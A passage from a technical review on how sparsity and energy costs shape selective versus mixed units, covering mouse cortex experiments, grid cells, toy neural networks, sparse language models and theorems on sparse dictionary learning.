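The same could happen in entorhinal recordings, where Hardcastle and colleagues (2017) found neurons tuned to mixtures of position, heading and speed. Dorrell and colleagues think many of these neurons really are mixed, and point to good evidence that some cells combine position with velocity to update the animal's estimate of where it is. Their simulation shows only that correlated variables can make a selective cell look mixed.

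### Rotating a recorded code

We can't tell whether the brain's choice of axes saves energy without knowing how much energy other axes would use. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, calculated this for mouse V1. They used public recordings of about 20,000 neurons in mice viewing striped patterns, and similar recordings for natural images.

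Their method starts with the vector r of the neurons' responses to a stimulus, measured relative to spontaneous firing. A random rotation Q turns the real neurons into artificial ones, each a weighted sum of many real neurons. Because firing rates cannot be negative, they then add the baseline δ that brings each artificial neuron's lowest response to zero:

$$s=Qr+\delta,\qquad \delta_i=-\min_{\text{stimuli}}(Qr)_i$$

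The cost is the average of s over neurons and stimuli. For nonnegative activity, this is an L1 cost divided by the number of neurons. Rotation does not change the dot products between responses, so a linear readout learns equally well from the real and the rotated code. Any difference in cost therefore comes from the choice of axes and the baselines those axes require.

Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the real code used much less activity than the randomly rotated ones, for both stripes and natural images. They estimated spikes from calcium signals, which track firing indirectly, but electrode recordings gave the same result. The real neurons were also more selective, with significantly higher lifetime sparseness.

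This is direct evidence that total activity is low along V1's axes, although random axes are a weak comparison. For example, suppose four neurons each respond at strength 1 to a different quarter of the stimuli, with exactly one active at a time. Their summed activity is 1. One rotation spreads each response across four artificial neurons at strengths of +0.5 or −0.5. One of these is always at +0.5, and the baseline adjustment shifts it to 0. After the adjustment, each of the other three is at 0 for half the stimuli and 1 for the other half. Each therefore averages 0.5, and the total rises to 1.5.

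The saving is the same whether the quarter of the stimuli that a neuron responds to contains only cats or a mix of cats, clocks and Korean text. The comparison shows that sparse, nonnegative responses use less energy than random mixtures of them, but not that each neuron responds to one feature.

Bordelon and Pehlevan also searched for the rotation with the lowest activity cost. Starting from the real code, they adjusted the axes step by step to lower the cost and reached a code that used less activity. V1's axes are therefore not even at a local minimum of this cost. Either something else also shapes them, or the cost leaves out something that matters to the brain.

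The energy argument leaves out noise, among other things. Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that rotated codes learn equally well if the noise is Gaussian, but not in general. If a neuron's variability grows with its firing rate, as in a Poisson process, a higher baseline makes its signal harder to read. Some of the rotated codes might then be worse for learning as well as using more energy. Even a perfect match between the real axes and the ones that use the least energy would only be a correlation, because neurons that became selective due to their wiring, or because selective responses are useful to later areas, would also save spikes.

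### Mice with less food

Changing an animal's energy supply tests cause more directly. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of adult male mice until they weighed 15% less than normal. They let the mice eat their fill before recording so that the results would reflect weeks of scarcity rather than momentary hunger.

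In V1, the excitatory currents into each neuron were 29% smaller in food-restricted mice than in controls (29 and 35 neurons, respectively). Pumping the ions back out therefore took 29% less energy. These currents account for 57% of the energy used for electrical signalling, according to the energy budget that Padamsey and colleagues cite, so the saving would be about 17% of that energy if every neuron made it. Firing rates did not change. The researchers attached a pipette to each cell, so they could also detect neurons that never spiked, including 8 of the 40 control neurons in the firing-rate comparison.

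The currents shrank because each receptor channel let less current through. Two changes kept the neurons firing. Their electrical resistance rose by 22%, so a given current had a larger effect on the voltage, and their resting voltage moved 6–7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike. These changes also amplified random fluctuations, so weak input, such as that from stripes away from the neuron's preferred angle, crossed the threshold more often. Orientation tuning was 32% broader in these neurons (n = 28) than in controls (n = 33).

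The loss of precision also appeared in populations of neurons and in behaviour. A decoder using the activity of many neurons could tell an outdoor scene from one in the home cage equally well in both groups, but it was worse at telling similar scenes apart in the food-restricted mice. In a swimming task, mice had to choose between two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. The food-restricted mice did as well as the controls when the patterns differed by 10 degrees, but worse when they differed by 7.5 degrees. The groups did not differ significantly at 5 degrees.

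The neurons in these mice fired as many spikes as before but used less energy to receive them. The L1 norm of their activity stayed about the same, while energy use and selectivity both fell. If energy scarcity acted only as a stronger L1 penalty on firing, we would expect fewer spikes. In this case, having less energy made the neurons less selective, because precision itself used energy.

The result is less informative about mixing, because a neuron that responds to a wider range of angles still responds to orientation, and the experiment did not test whether neurons began to combine orientation with something unrelated. The experiment also covered only a few weeks of adult life, and pressure to save energy could have a different effect over development or evolution. The change in tuning seems to be regulated, because ten days of extra leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored normal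 tuning in food-restricted mice.

A follow-up found weaker effects in females. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, compared mice of both sexes after the same percentage loss of weight:

| Change with food restriction | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Leptin in the blood | −72% | −28% |
| Energy use in V1 | −24% | −12% |
| Orientation selectivity | −27% | −13% |

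None of the changes in females was statistically significant. Padamsey and colleagues conclude that the female cortex is more resilient, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. The estimated changes in energy use and selectivity are both about half of those in males, which fits the idea that the two fall together.

### Grid cells near rewards

The theorems on nonnegative codes suggest a different kind of test, which would change the combinations of features while keeping the energy supply constant. Two experiments on grid cells came close to this, though they weren't designed to test it. Boccara and colleagues (2019) found that the grid pattern warped towards places where animals received rewards, so the cells became mixed, responding to both position and reward. Butler and colleagues (2019) found that rewards rotated the pattern but the cells still encoded only position.

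Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed for a whole day, while Butler and colleagues alternated between periods with a specific rewarded location and periods in which animals searched for randomly scattered rewards. Position and reward were dependent in both experiments, because some places were much more likely to contain a reward in Butler and colleagues' experiment too. This contradicts Whittington and colleagues' first explanation of the different results, which was that position and reward were independent in one experiment but not the other.

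Dorrell and colleagues replaced independence with the weaker condition of range independence. The random periods made every combination of position and reward possible, even if some were rare, so the code that uses the least energy keeps the two in separate cells. With fixed rewards, some combinations never occurred, so mixed cells needed a smaller baseline and used less energy than separate ones.

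They checked this reasoning in a linear recurrent network with nonnegative activity and energy costs. The network moved through simulated rooms and had to report its position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the rewards were scattered at random, and in the others they were at one of two fixed locations. Position and reward were encoded by separate units even as the share of rooms with fixed reward locations increased. Units mixed the two only when every room had fixed reward locations.

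The explanation fits both experiments, but Dorrell and colleagues developed it after the results were known, and two experiments can differ in many ways besides where the rewards are placed. It predicts that adding some periods of randomly placed rewards to Boccara and colleagues' design would stop the grid from warping, even if most rewards stayed where they were. Physiologists could test this within a single experiment. It is harder to predict how many random periods would be needed, because a brain that tolerates small errors could ignore very rare combinations and go on mixing.

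## Networks trained with a penalty on their own activity

Researchers can train the same artificial network with and without an L1 penalty and then inspect every unit, whereas physiologists can't rerun an animal's development on a different energy budget. In small networks, researchers also know the true features because they generate the data themselves.

### How one unit ends up with two features

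When features outnumber units, it is easy to explain why one unit represents several features. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this also happens when there are plenty of units, and that an L1 penalty can cause it. They call this incidental polysemanticity because it comes from the network's random initial weights rather than a shortage of units.

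An earlier write-up from the same group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the mechanism in a small autoencoder with n features and m hidden units, where m is at least n. Each training input contains exactly one feature at strength 1. The hidden units are linear, so they can be positive or negative. The output layer reuses the hidden layer's weights in reverse and then applies a ReLU. Let Wᵢ be the list of m weights that connect feature i to the hidden units. Since features occur one at a time, Wᵢ is also the hidden layer's whole response to feature i. The loss is

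$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\Big[\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2\big)^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2+\lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_1\Big]$$

The first term is lowest when every Wᵢ has length 1, the second penalises features whose responses point in similar directions, and the third is the L1 cost.

Take the first and third terms alone. Up to a constant factor, the first makes a positive weight w grow at a rate of (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w, which is faster for larger weights. The L1 cost shrinks every weight at the same rate, λ. A weight therefore grows only if it is above the threshold

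$$\theta=\frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2}$$

Once the length of Wᵢ has settled, this threshold is close to the sum of the squared weights divided by the sum of their absolute values. For the weights (0.7, 0.5, 0.5), that is 0.99/1.7, or about 0.58, so the first weight grows and the other two shrink. As the small weights shrink, the threshold rises above the next smallest, until only one weight is left. This takes training time proportional to 1/λ. The remaining weight most likely belongs to the unit that had the largest weight at the start.

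Each feature's weights compete almost independently of the other features' weights, so two features can end up on the same unit. The chance that their largest starting weights belong to the same unit is 1/m. If those two weights have the same sign, the second term of the loss pushes both toward zero, and at least one of the features has to move to another unit. If they have opposite signs, the dot product is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, and both features can stay. The unit might then represent a dog with +1 and an airplane with −1, and the ReLU at the output prevents each from activating the other's output.

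About half of the collisions have opposite signs. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of mixed units is therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac1m\cdot\frac12\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

The group trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units. The formula predicts about 64 mixed units in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest, and the observed counts were fairly close to its predictions. It predicts fewer than one mixed unit only in networks with more than 16,384 hidden units, or 64 per feature.

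The mixed code has the same loss as a code with one feature per unit. Both reconstruct the input equally well, and both incur the same L1 penalty because each feature activates one unit either way. The starting weights determine which code the network learns. The L1 penalty is the only part of this loss that aligns features with units. In this network it produces a localised code, with one unit per feature, but not a selective one, with one feature per unit.

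The result depends heavily on the assumption that features do not occur together in the data. If a dog and an airplane appeared together, their contributions to the shared unit would cancel and the network would output neither, so sharing the unit would cause errors. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that mixing would mostly disappear if features occurred together often enough. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They had not yet varied how often features occur together, which seems to me the obvious next experiment.

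The hidden units also have to be able to go negative, because a ReLU unit would output zero for the airplane and this collision would lose information. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that two features could also share a unit harmlessly if they never occur in the same context, since a later layer could use the context to tell which one is present. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the units, not just an L1 penalty, can cause incidental mixing.

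Researchers therefore cannot tell from a list of mixed units why the units are mixed. Shi and colleagues point out that to show superposition, researchers would have to recover more features than the layer has units. Adding units until there is one per feature can remove the need for superposition, but accidental collisions become rare only when the number of units approaches the square of the number of features. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a repair that needs fewer extra units. It copies a mixed unit, halves the outgoing weights of both copies, adds a little noise and resumes training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

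### Equal losses with different units

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) used a task with more realistic inputs. Each input contained about 8 of 512 features, with strengths between 0 and 1. A fixed random projection compressed them into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover all 512 strengths. The features were therefore in superposition at the input, but the hidden layer usually had 1,024 ReLU units, twice the number of features.

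Each feature was presented alone at strength 1, and a unit counted as monosemantic if its strongest response made up more than 99.9% of its total response across all 512 features. This test is much stricter than any that physiologists can apply to a neuron, because it covers every feature.

Even without an L1 penalty, networks with the same loss had very different units. Low learning rates produced many units that responded to more than one feature. At the highest learning rate in one set of runs, 503 features each had one monosemantic unit, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic units. Since these solutions had the same task error, the course of training determined which one the network reached.

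An L1 penalty on the hidden units gave Jermyn and colleagues some control over how many units became monosemantic. If the penalty was too weak, more units stayed mixed, and if it was too strong, the network did worse at the task. They got about as many monosemantic units without any penalty by starting the units' biases near −1, which kept every unit from firing at first. A small decay on the biases then let the units begin to fire. The loss was slightly lower this way than with the best L1 penalty.

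It makes sense that the two methods give similar results, because a ReLU unit with a negative bias subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero, as the L1 cost did in the single-unit example from sparse coding. A rough estimate shows why this helps. Random directions of length 1 in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8. With eight other features present, a unit that reads along its own feature's direction picks up interference of about ±0.2. A bias of −0.4 would keep its output at zero on most inputs that don't contain its feature.

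The networks with negative starting biases still had some mixed units, and the number of these was close to the number of input dimensions. There were 33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128. Jermyn and colleagues found that these units together make a linear adjustment to the output, which reflects how confident the network should be in its answer. Mixing is how the units make this adjustment, whereas the collisions in the smaller autoencoder were accidents.

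The networks could learn nearly one unit per feature from sparse inputs, but units became more mixed once an input held more than about 16 features. At 128 features per input, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic units were left.

Whether monosemanticity increased the loss also depended on the number of units. The networks with negative starting biases had slightly lower losses than the more mixed networks when they had more than 512 units, but slightly higher losses when they had 256 to 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that networks mix features because they have too few units for the task. A language model probably has too few, since the text it has to predict depends on an enormous number of features.

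### One active unit and four features

The language models that Bricken and colleagues limited to one active unit at a time still had mixed units. They explain this with an example network that has a single unit, which either fires or doesn't. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each determines the next word. The network predicts that word from the unit's output alone. Its loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. This is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word.

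If the unit fires only for A, the model predicts the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three words, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. A unit that mixes two features therefore gives better predictions than one that detects only a single feature.

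This example has no penalty on firing, so I have added one. Let each firing add a cost c to the loss. Since the unit is either 0 or 1, this is an L1 cost and an L0 cost at once. The totals are:

| The unit fires for | Share of inputs | Prediction loss | Total, c = 0.2 | Total, c = 1 | Total, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | **1.39** |
| A | 1/4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | **1.07** | 1.57 |
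| A or B | 1/2 | 0.69 | **0.79** | 1.19 | 2.19 |
| A, B or C | 3/4 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.57 | 3.07 |

The single-feature detector has a lower total than the mixed unit when c/4 is more than the 0.13 that mixing saves, which means c above about 0.52. It has a lower total than a silent unit when c is below about 2.25. The penalty therefore produces a monosemantic unit when c is between those values, a mixed unit when c is lower, and a silent unit when c is higher.

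An activity cost can therefore reverse the preference for mixing, but only by making the predictions worse, and only if the cost is within a certain range. This range depends on the number of features. With 100 equally common features instead of four, the cost has to be between about 4.2 and 5.6. At c = 3, which silences the unit in the four-feature example, the unit with the lowest total would respond to five of the 100 features. A real network has many units, and its features differ greatly in frequency and usefulness, so a single value of λ is unlikely to work for all of them.

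A strict limit of one active unit doesn't help in the same way. If exactly one unit must fire on every input, a penalty per firing adds the same amount to every code. Two such units could divide the four features as A and B against C and D, for a loss of 0.69, or as A against B, C and D, for a loss of 0.82. The even split has the lower loss and leaves both units mixed. Every feature could have its own unit only if there were four units, and the loss would then be zero. So in this example, whether each feature gets its own unit depends on the number of units as well as on sparsity.

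The result also depends on the loss function. Suppose the model is trained to minimize the squared error between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the correct word and 0 for the others. If the unit fires for A alone, the error is 0 a quarter of the time and 2/3 otherwise, which averages 0.5. If it fires for A or B, the error is always 0.5. The two options tie, and in general every way of splitting a given number of equally common features into two groups gives the same average error. Any positive firing cost below 1 then makes the single-feature detector the best option.

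Bricken and colleagues argued that squared error can leave mixed and monosemantic codes tied or even favour the monosemantic ones, while language models train on cross-entropy. They concluded that no change of architecture would give a fully monosemantic language model, and turned to SAEs, which use squared error. Their argument against *fully* monosemantic models seems sound to me for networks with too few units, but we can infer less from it about how far sparsity can reduce mixing in networks with very many units.

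### L1 in a language model's feed-forward layers

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) put an L1 penalty on language models' own units to make the models faster, because a chip can skip the calculations for silent units. They trained models of up to 2 billion parameters, penalising the average absolute activation in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, each of these layers has 5,632 units.

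| 1.5-billion-parameter model | No penalty | Recommended L1 penalty | Same penalty, restarting dead units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average active units per layer | 911 | 29 | 29 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.255 | 2.297 | 2.298 |
| Average accuracy on seven tasks | 46.4% | 46.2% | 46.6% |

The L1 penalty cut the number of active units by a factor of about 30 and raised the cross-entropy by less than 2%. With software written to take advantage of the inactive units, the model ran about 18% faster and used about 12% less energy per token (word fragment). The penalty does save energy here, but by making more activations zero rather than by making activations smaller.

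Training can't have lowered the penalty only by shrinking the model's activations and enlarging the outgoing weights, since that would have left 911 units active.

Some of the sparsity came from dead units. More than 30% of units fell permanently silent under the recommended penalty, most of them early in training. Cetin and colleagues nearly eliminated dead units by nudging their incoming weights towards random values after every training step. The average number of active units stayed at 29, so the sparsity did not depend on dead units. At the strongest penalty they tried, less than one unit per layer was active on average, although a few tokens still activated several hundred.

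The inactivity doesn't show that the remaining units are monosemantic. If 30% of the units are dead and 29 are active at a time, an average living unit fires on about 0.7% of tokens. A unit could fire that often by responding to one fairly common feature, or to seven unrelated features that each occur in one token out of a thousand. Cetin and colleagues found that place names and chemical terms activate far more units than fragments of web addresses do. That measures how many units a token activates (population sparseness), not what any one unit responds to.

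Ordinary language models are also fairly sparse without a penalty. In the table, 84% of the units are already silent on an average token. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) studied models whose activation functions rarely give exact zeros. They set the smallest activations to zero and measured the largest share they could remove while keeping 99% of the model's performance. That share tended to rise with model size. If sparsity were enough to produce monosemantic units, models would become easier to interpret as they grew, even without a penalty.

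### Sparse models whose units were tested

The best evidence on what units in sparse language models respond to comes from models that cap the number of active units instead of using an L1 penalty. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model with a TopK rule, which keeps the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The paper uses an automated interpretability score to compare the model's neurons with those of dense models. Such scores generally measure how well a short description of a neuron predicts when it will fire, and random guessing gets 0.5.

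| Model | Interpretability score |
|---|---|
| Small dense model | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same loss as the sparse one | 0.605 |
| Dense model with the same width as the sparse one | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 0.866 |

Width accounts for some of the improvement, but the sparse model scores far higher than the dense model of the same width, so the cap on activity seems to make the neurons much easier to describe. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Bricken and colleagues' conclusion, but it is consistent with their example, in which units are mixed because there are too few of them. A high score doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic, because "Korean text or HTTP requests" is an accurate description of a neuron that responds to both.

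*TopK Language Models* (2025) reports similar models that perform about as well as dense ones. One of their neurons is strongly associated with the concept of work, and amplifying it steers the model towards writing about work. This is evidence that the neuron affects the output in the expected way, which an activity score can't provide. But the neuron is a chosen example, so we can't infer from it how many others behave like that.

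Any claim that a penalty made units interpretable needs a comparison with units trained without one, which may be more interpretable than is usually assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of language models with no added penalty describe the model's computations as sparsely as SAE latents do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. In a task that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate step. These results are evidence that a computation can use few neurons, but they don't show how many features each neuron has, because every neuron in a small set could still respond to several features.

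A single layer of a network can also be replaced by a larger one, trained with an L1 penalty on its activity to give the same outputs from the same inputs. In one trial on a small model of children's stories, the new layer had four times as many units as the old one. About 29% of the new units were near-copies of original neurons, roughly one for each, and were just as mixed. The others fired less often and were easier to describe, at least in one person's ratings of a sample. Raising the penalty made the layer rely less on the copies but increased the error, and beyond a certain point more units stopped firing altogether. A penalty strong enough to eliminate the old mixed code was too strong for the new layer to reproduce the original well.

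### Penalising connections

Activity costs do not measure how many connections a code needs. In the two-feature example, suppose each feature arrives on its own input and has to leave on its own output. The aligned code needs two connections into the hidden units and two out of them, while the 45-degree code needs four in each direction. This difference does not depend on how the features are distributed, so a cost on connections favours alignment even for uniform features, where an L1 cost on activity favours mixing.

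The condition about inputs and outputs may explain why the L1 penalty on weights did not produce selective units in Whittington and colleagues' experiment with uniform factors. The inputs and outputs were both random mixtures, so the aligned code needed as many connections as any other. A language model reads and writes separate tokens, so its inputs and outputs both have natural axes.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI under a strict limit on connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, tightening the limit during the first part of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This limit is an L0 constraint on weights, not an L1 penalty on activity. They also kept only the largest quarter of the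 activations at each point in the network, a much looser limit than the 0.5% in Cetin and colleagues' model.

The models learned from Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, Gao and colleagues froze as many parts of the network as possible at their average activity to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training data. Freezing only the parts in the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model depended on them.

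In the circuit for closing strings, one early unit is positive after either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Like the signed units in the small autoencoder, the second unit could be counted as one feature or two. It responds to two kinds of mark, but "type of quotation mark" is a sensible single feature.

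Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested and stores the depth as the size of an activation. Because the circuit averages over the preceding text, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A confirmed prediction like this is stronger evidence for an interpretation than a label that fits the inputs on which a unit fires.

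When Gao and colleagues checked units from the circuits on the full range of training text, only some were monosemantic, responding to exactly one thing. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful, or that the models are too narrow, with thousands of units where large SAEs have millions of latents. The second explanation would fit Jermyn and colleagues' finding that mixing fell as the hidden layer grew.

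Sparsity in connections and sparsity in activity also affect each other. Models with fewer connections developed heavier-tailed activity without being trained for it. They could also have more active units before their features became mixed. Adding some activation sparsity to the limit on connections improved the trade-off between performance and circuit size, but adding too much made it worse. Jermyn and colleagues likewise found that the strictest L1 constraint was not the best.

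A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested single connections instead of units. A substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

It matters which connections remain. Jermyn and colleagues found that removing even a modest number at random before training made the loss much worse. Gao and colleagues instead selected the connections during training. They estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and they don't expect such models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. For the largest language models, researchers therefore still have to interpret units that nobody trained to be readable.

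## When sparse dictionary learning provably recovers features

Finding a network's true features when they outnumber its dimensions involves three problems. The easiest is working out which features are active when we already know their directions. Learning the directions from data is harder, and doing so with an encoder that computes each code in a single pass is harder still.

### A known dictionary

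Suppose we know every direction in the dictionary D, each has length 1, and we want to find the code z behind an activation vector x = Dz. The coherence of the dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its directions:

$$\mu=\max_{i\ne j}|d_i\cdot d_j|$$

It is 0 if all directions are at right angles and 1 if two of them lie on the same line. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that if k features are active and

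$$k<\frac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big)$$

then the true code has a lower L1 cost than any other code that reproduces x exactly. With a coherence of 0.1 the right side is 5.5, so L1 minimisation is certain to find the true code for up to five active features.

The proof is short. Let n be the difference between some other exact code and the true one. Both codes give the same x, so Dn = 0. Taking the dot product with dᵢ gives

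$$n_i=-\sum_{j\ne i}(d_i\cdot d_j)\,n_j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |n_i|\le\frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\lVert n\rVert_1$$

With μ = 0.1, no feature can account for more than 1/11 of the total change in the code. The change can lower the L1 cost only on features that were active, and five of those account for at most 5/11 of the change. At least 6/11 falls on inactive features, where any change raises the cost.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and L1 often does better. In the earlier example with four features in three dimensions, the cat and tree directions overlap by 0.82, so the guarantee covers only inputs with one active feature. But the only way to change an exact code without changing the input it represents is to exchange a cat, a car and a clock at strength 1 for a tree at strength 2, or the reverse, in any multiple. The tree has the lower L1 cost, so with nonnegative latents L1 minimisation recovers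 every pair of features and fails only when the cat, car and clock are all present.

Choosing better directions doesn't extend the coherence guarantee very far. By the Welch bound, 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions, the size of the largest SAE Bricken and colleagues trained, must have a coherence of at least 0.044, so the guarantee covers at most 11 active features. Shi and colleagues point out that a stronger property, restricted isometry, can guarantee recovery of many more. It requires the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of every code with few active features. With suitable directions, L1 minimisation can recover any k of n features from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k).

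All of these guarantees apply to minimising L1 among codes that reproduce x exactly. The SAE loss allows some reconstruction error, so the L1 penalty shrinks activations even when the right latents are active.

### Learning the directions

A dictionary is identifiable if the best solution must recover the true directions, up to order and scale. The classical results differ in what they assume about the data.

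Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) studied the case where the number of features, n, equals the number of dimensions. They assumed that each feature is present independently, with a random strength. Under these assumptions, about n log n samples determine the dictionary uniquely. Their algorithm, based on L1 minimisation, finds it in reasonable time if each input contains at most on the order of √n features and more samples are available.

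Gribonval and Schnass (2010) studied when the true dictionary and codes are a local minimum of the L1 cost. They derived algebraic conditions for dictionaries of any size, but their result on sample size again assumes as many features as dimensions. If the directions overlap little enough and features occur independently, about n log n samples are typically sufficient. Wu and Yu's conditions, which we used for two overlapping features, are also local. Local results don't establish whether training ends up near the true dictionary.

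Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved that features can be recovered even when there are more features than dimensions. They assume that at most k features are active at once, that no two codes this sparse produce the same data, and that the data contain enough examples of the possible combinations. Any method that reproduces the data with at most k active latents must then have found the true features. The cap of k is an L0 limit, and the result doesn't involve L1. The general guarantee requires a huge amount of data, since 1,000 features taken five at a time form about 8 trillion combinations. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), among others, proved recovery from far fewer samples by assuming random codes and weakly overlapping feature directions.

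These results assume the number of features is known, but for a language model it isn't. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that at most K features are active at once, that every set of K features can occur with sufficiently varied strengths, and that a one-sided form of restricted isometry holds. Under the same isometry condition, no dictionary can reproduce the data with fewer than K active latents, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active latents on some inputs. In their example, a latent for "sidewalk with tree" reduces the number of active latents on a street scene, but an isolated tree then needs that latent plus another to subtract the sidewalk.

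A second theorem covers an SAE with fewer latents than features. If its error is close to the lowest possible, the SAE approximately recovers the most common features in the data, provided that for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. Peng and colleagues again use a hard limit on the number of active latents, and they don't prove that training reaches such a low error.

### One pass through an encoder

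An SAE encoder computes each latent regardless of what the others already explain, so the latents don't compete as they do during L1 minimisation.

In the four-feature example, L1 minimisation gives the right cat value for a lone cat, a lone tree, and a cat next to a car or a clock, but no choice of weights w for the cat latent gets all of these right. To give the right value for a lone cat at every strength, the latent must have zero offset, and w must give 1 for a cat at strength 1. To output zero for a tree, w must give zero or less for a tree. But a cat, a car and a clock add up to two trees, so the values that w gives for a car and a clock must sum to −1 or less. At least one of them is therefore negative, and the cat latent is too low when that object appears next to a cat. With the weights (0.5, 0.5, −1), for example, a cat next to a car gives 0.5 instead of 1.

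Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to k² to recover every combination of k active features. Doubling k therefore requires about four times as many dimensions with a linear map but only about twice as many with sparse optimisation, so the difference grows as more features are active. An SAE encoder adds a ReLU to its linear map, so neither figure applies to it exactly.

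Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on synthetic data with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions. The SAEs had no L1 cost and kept the 40 activations largest in magnitude, whether positive or negative. Two training runs learned nearly the same dictionary, with an average cosine of 0.94 between matched directions. Yet of the latents active in either run on a given input, only 49% were active in both. When they kept the same dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a slower method that picks directions one at a time, the overlap rose to 91%, so most of the disagreement came from the encoders.

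An encoder that refines its code over five steps raised the overlap to 99.7% and nearly eliminated the reconstruction error. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, it also lowered the error, but the overlap between runs fell from 53% to 38%. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower overlap to difficulties in optimisation, meaning that training may not find the better code that the encoder can represent.

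### Proofs that an SAE finds the true features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a simplified form of SAE training finds every true feature. L1 doesn't appear in the theorem. Each latent instead has a fixed negative bias, which keeps it silent on most inputs. Their main assumptions are:

- Each input contains at most a small, fixed number of features, with nonnegative strengths.
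- Of the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.
- The feature directions are random, so they are nearly at right angles when there are many dimensions.
- All features are about equally common, and each is strong in enough of the inputs that contain it.
- The SAE is very wide, and its output is scaled so small that latents don't affect one another's training.

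The second assumption is strict. With 100,000 features, 1/√n is about 0.3%, but in our earlier example, 80% of the pictures with a leash also contained a dog.

The required width is also very large. If latents are active on a fraction p of inputs and a feature's strength is h in a reasonable share of the inputs that contain it, the theorem needs roughly

$$n\,(1/p)^{1/h^2}$$

latents, with each input's strengths scaled so that their squares add up to 1. For inputs with three equally strong features, h² is 1/3. With 1,000 features and latents active on 0.5% of inputs, this comes to 8 billion latents. Chen and colleagues needed only a few times as many latents as features in their simulations. They explain that once one latent has learned a feature, the feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so other latents stop learning it. The proof leaves out this interaction.

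The theorem guarantees that each feature has at least one latent whose weights point almost exactly in its direction. It doesn't cover the remaining latents, which could still mix features, so it doesn't establish that each unit represents one feature.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study SAEs with tied weights, where the decoder's weight matrix is the transpose of the encoder's. They leave out the offsets and the L1 penalty, so the sparsity comes entirely from the data. In the limit where features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one, the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction error. This solution is unique if there are exactly as many latents as features.

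The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, so the theorem covers at most twice as many features as dimensions. Researchers who train SAEs on language models usually assume there are many more.

Features interfere when sparsity is less extreme. In an example from Cui and colleagues, two features with opposite directions have strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They partly cancel, leaving only 0.2 in the activations, and the SAE's latents are 0.2 and 0. This resembles the shrinkage that an L1 cost causes, even though the example has no such cost. No encoder could do better on this input, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activations.

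### Zero error without a true feature

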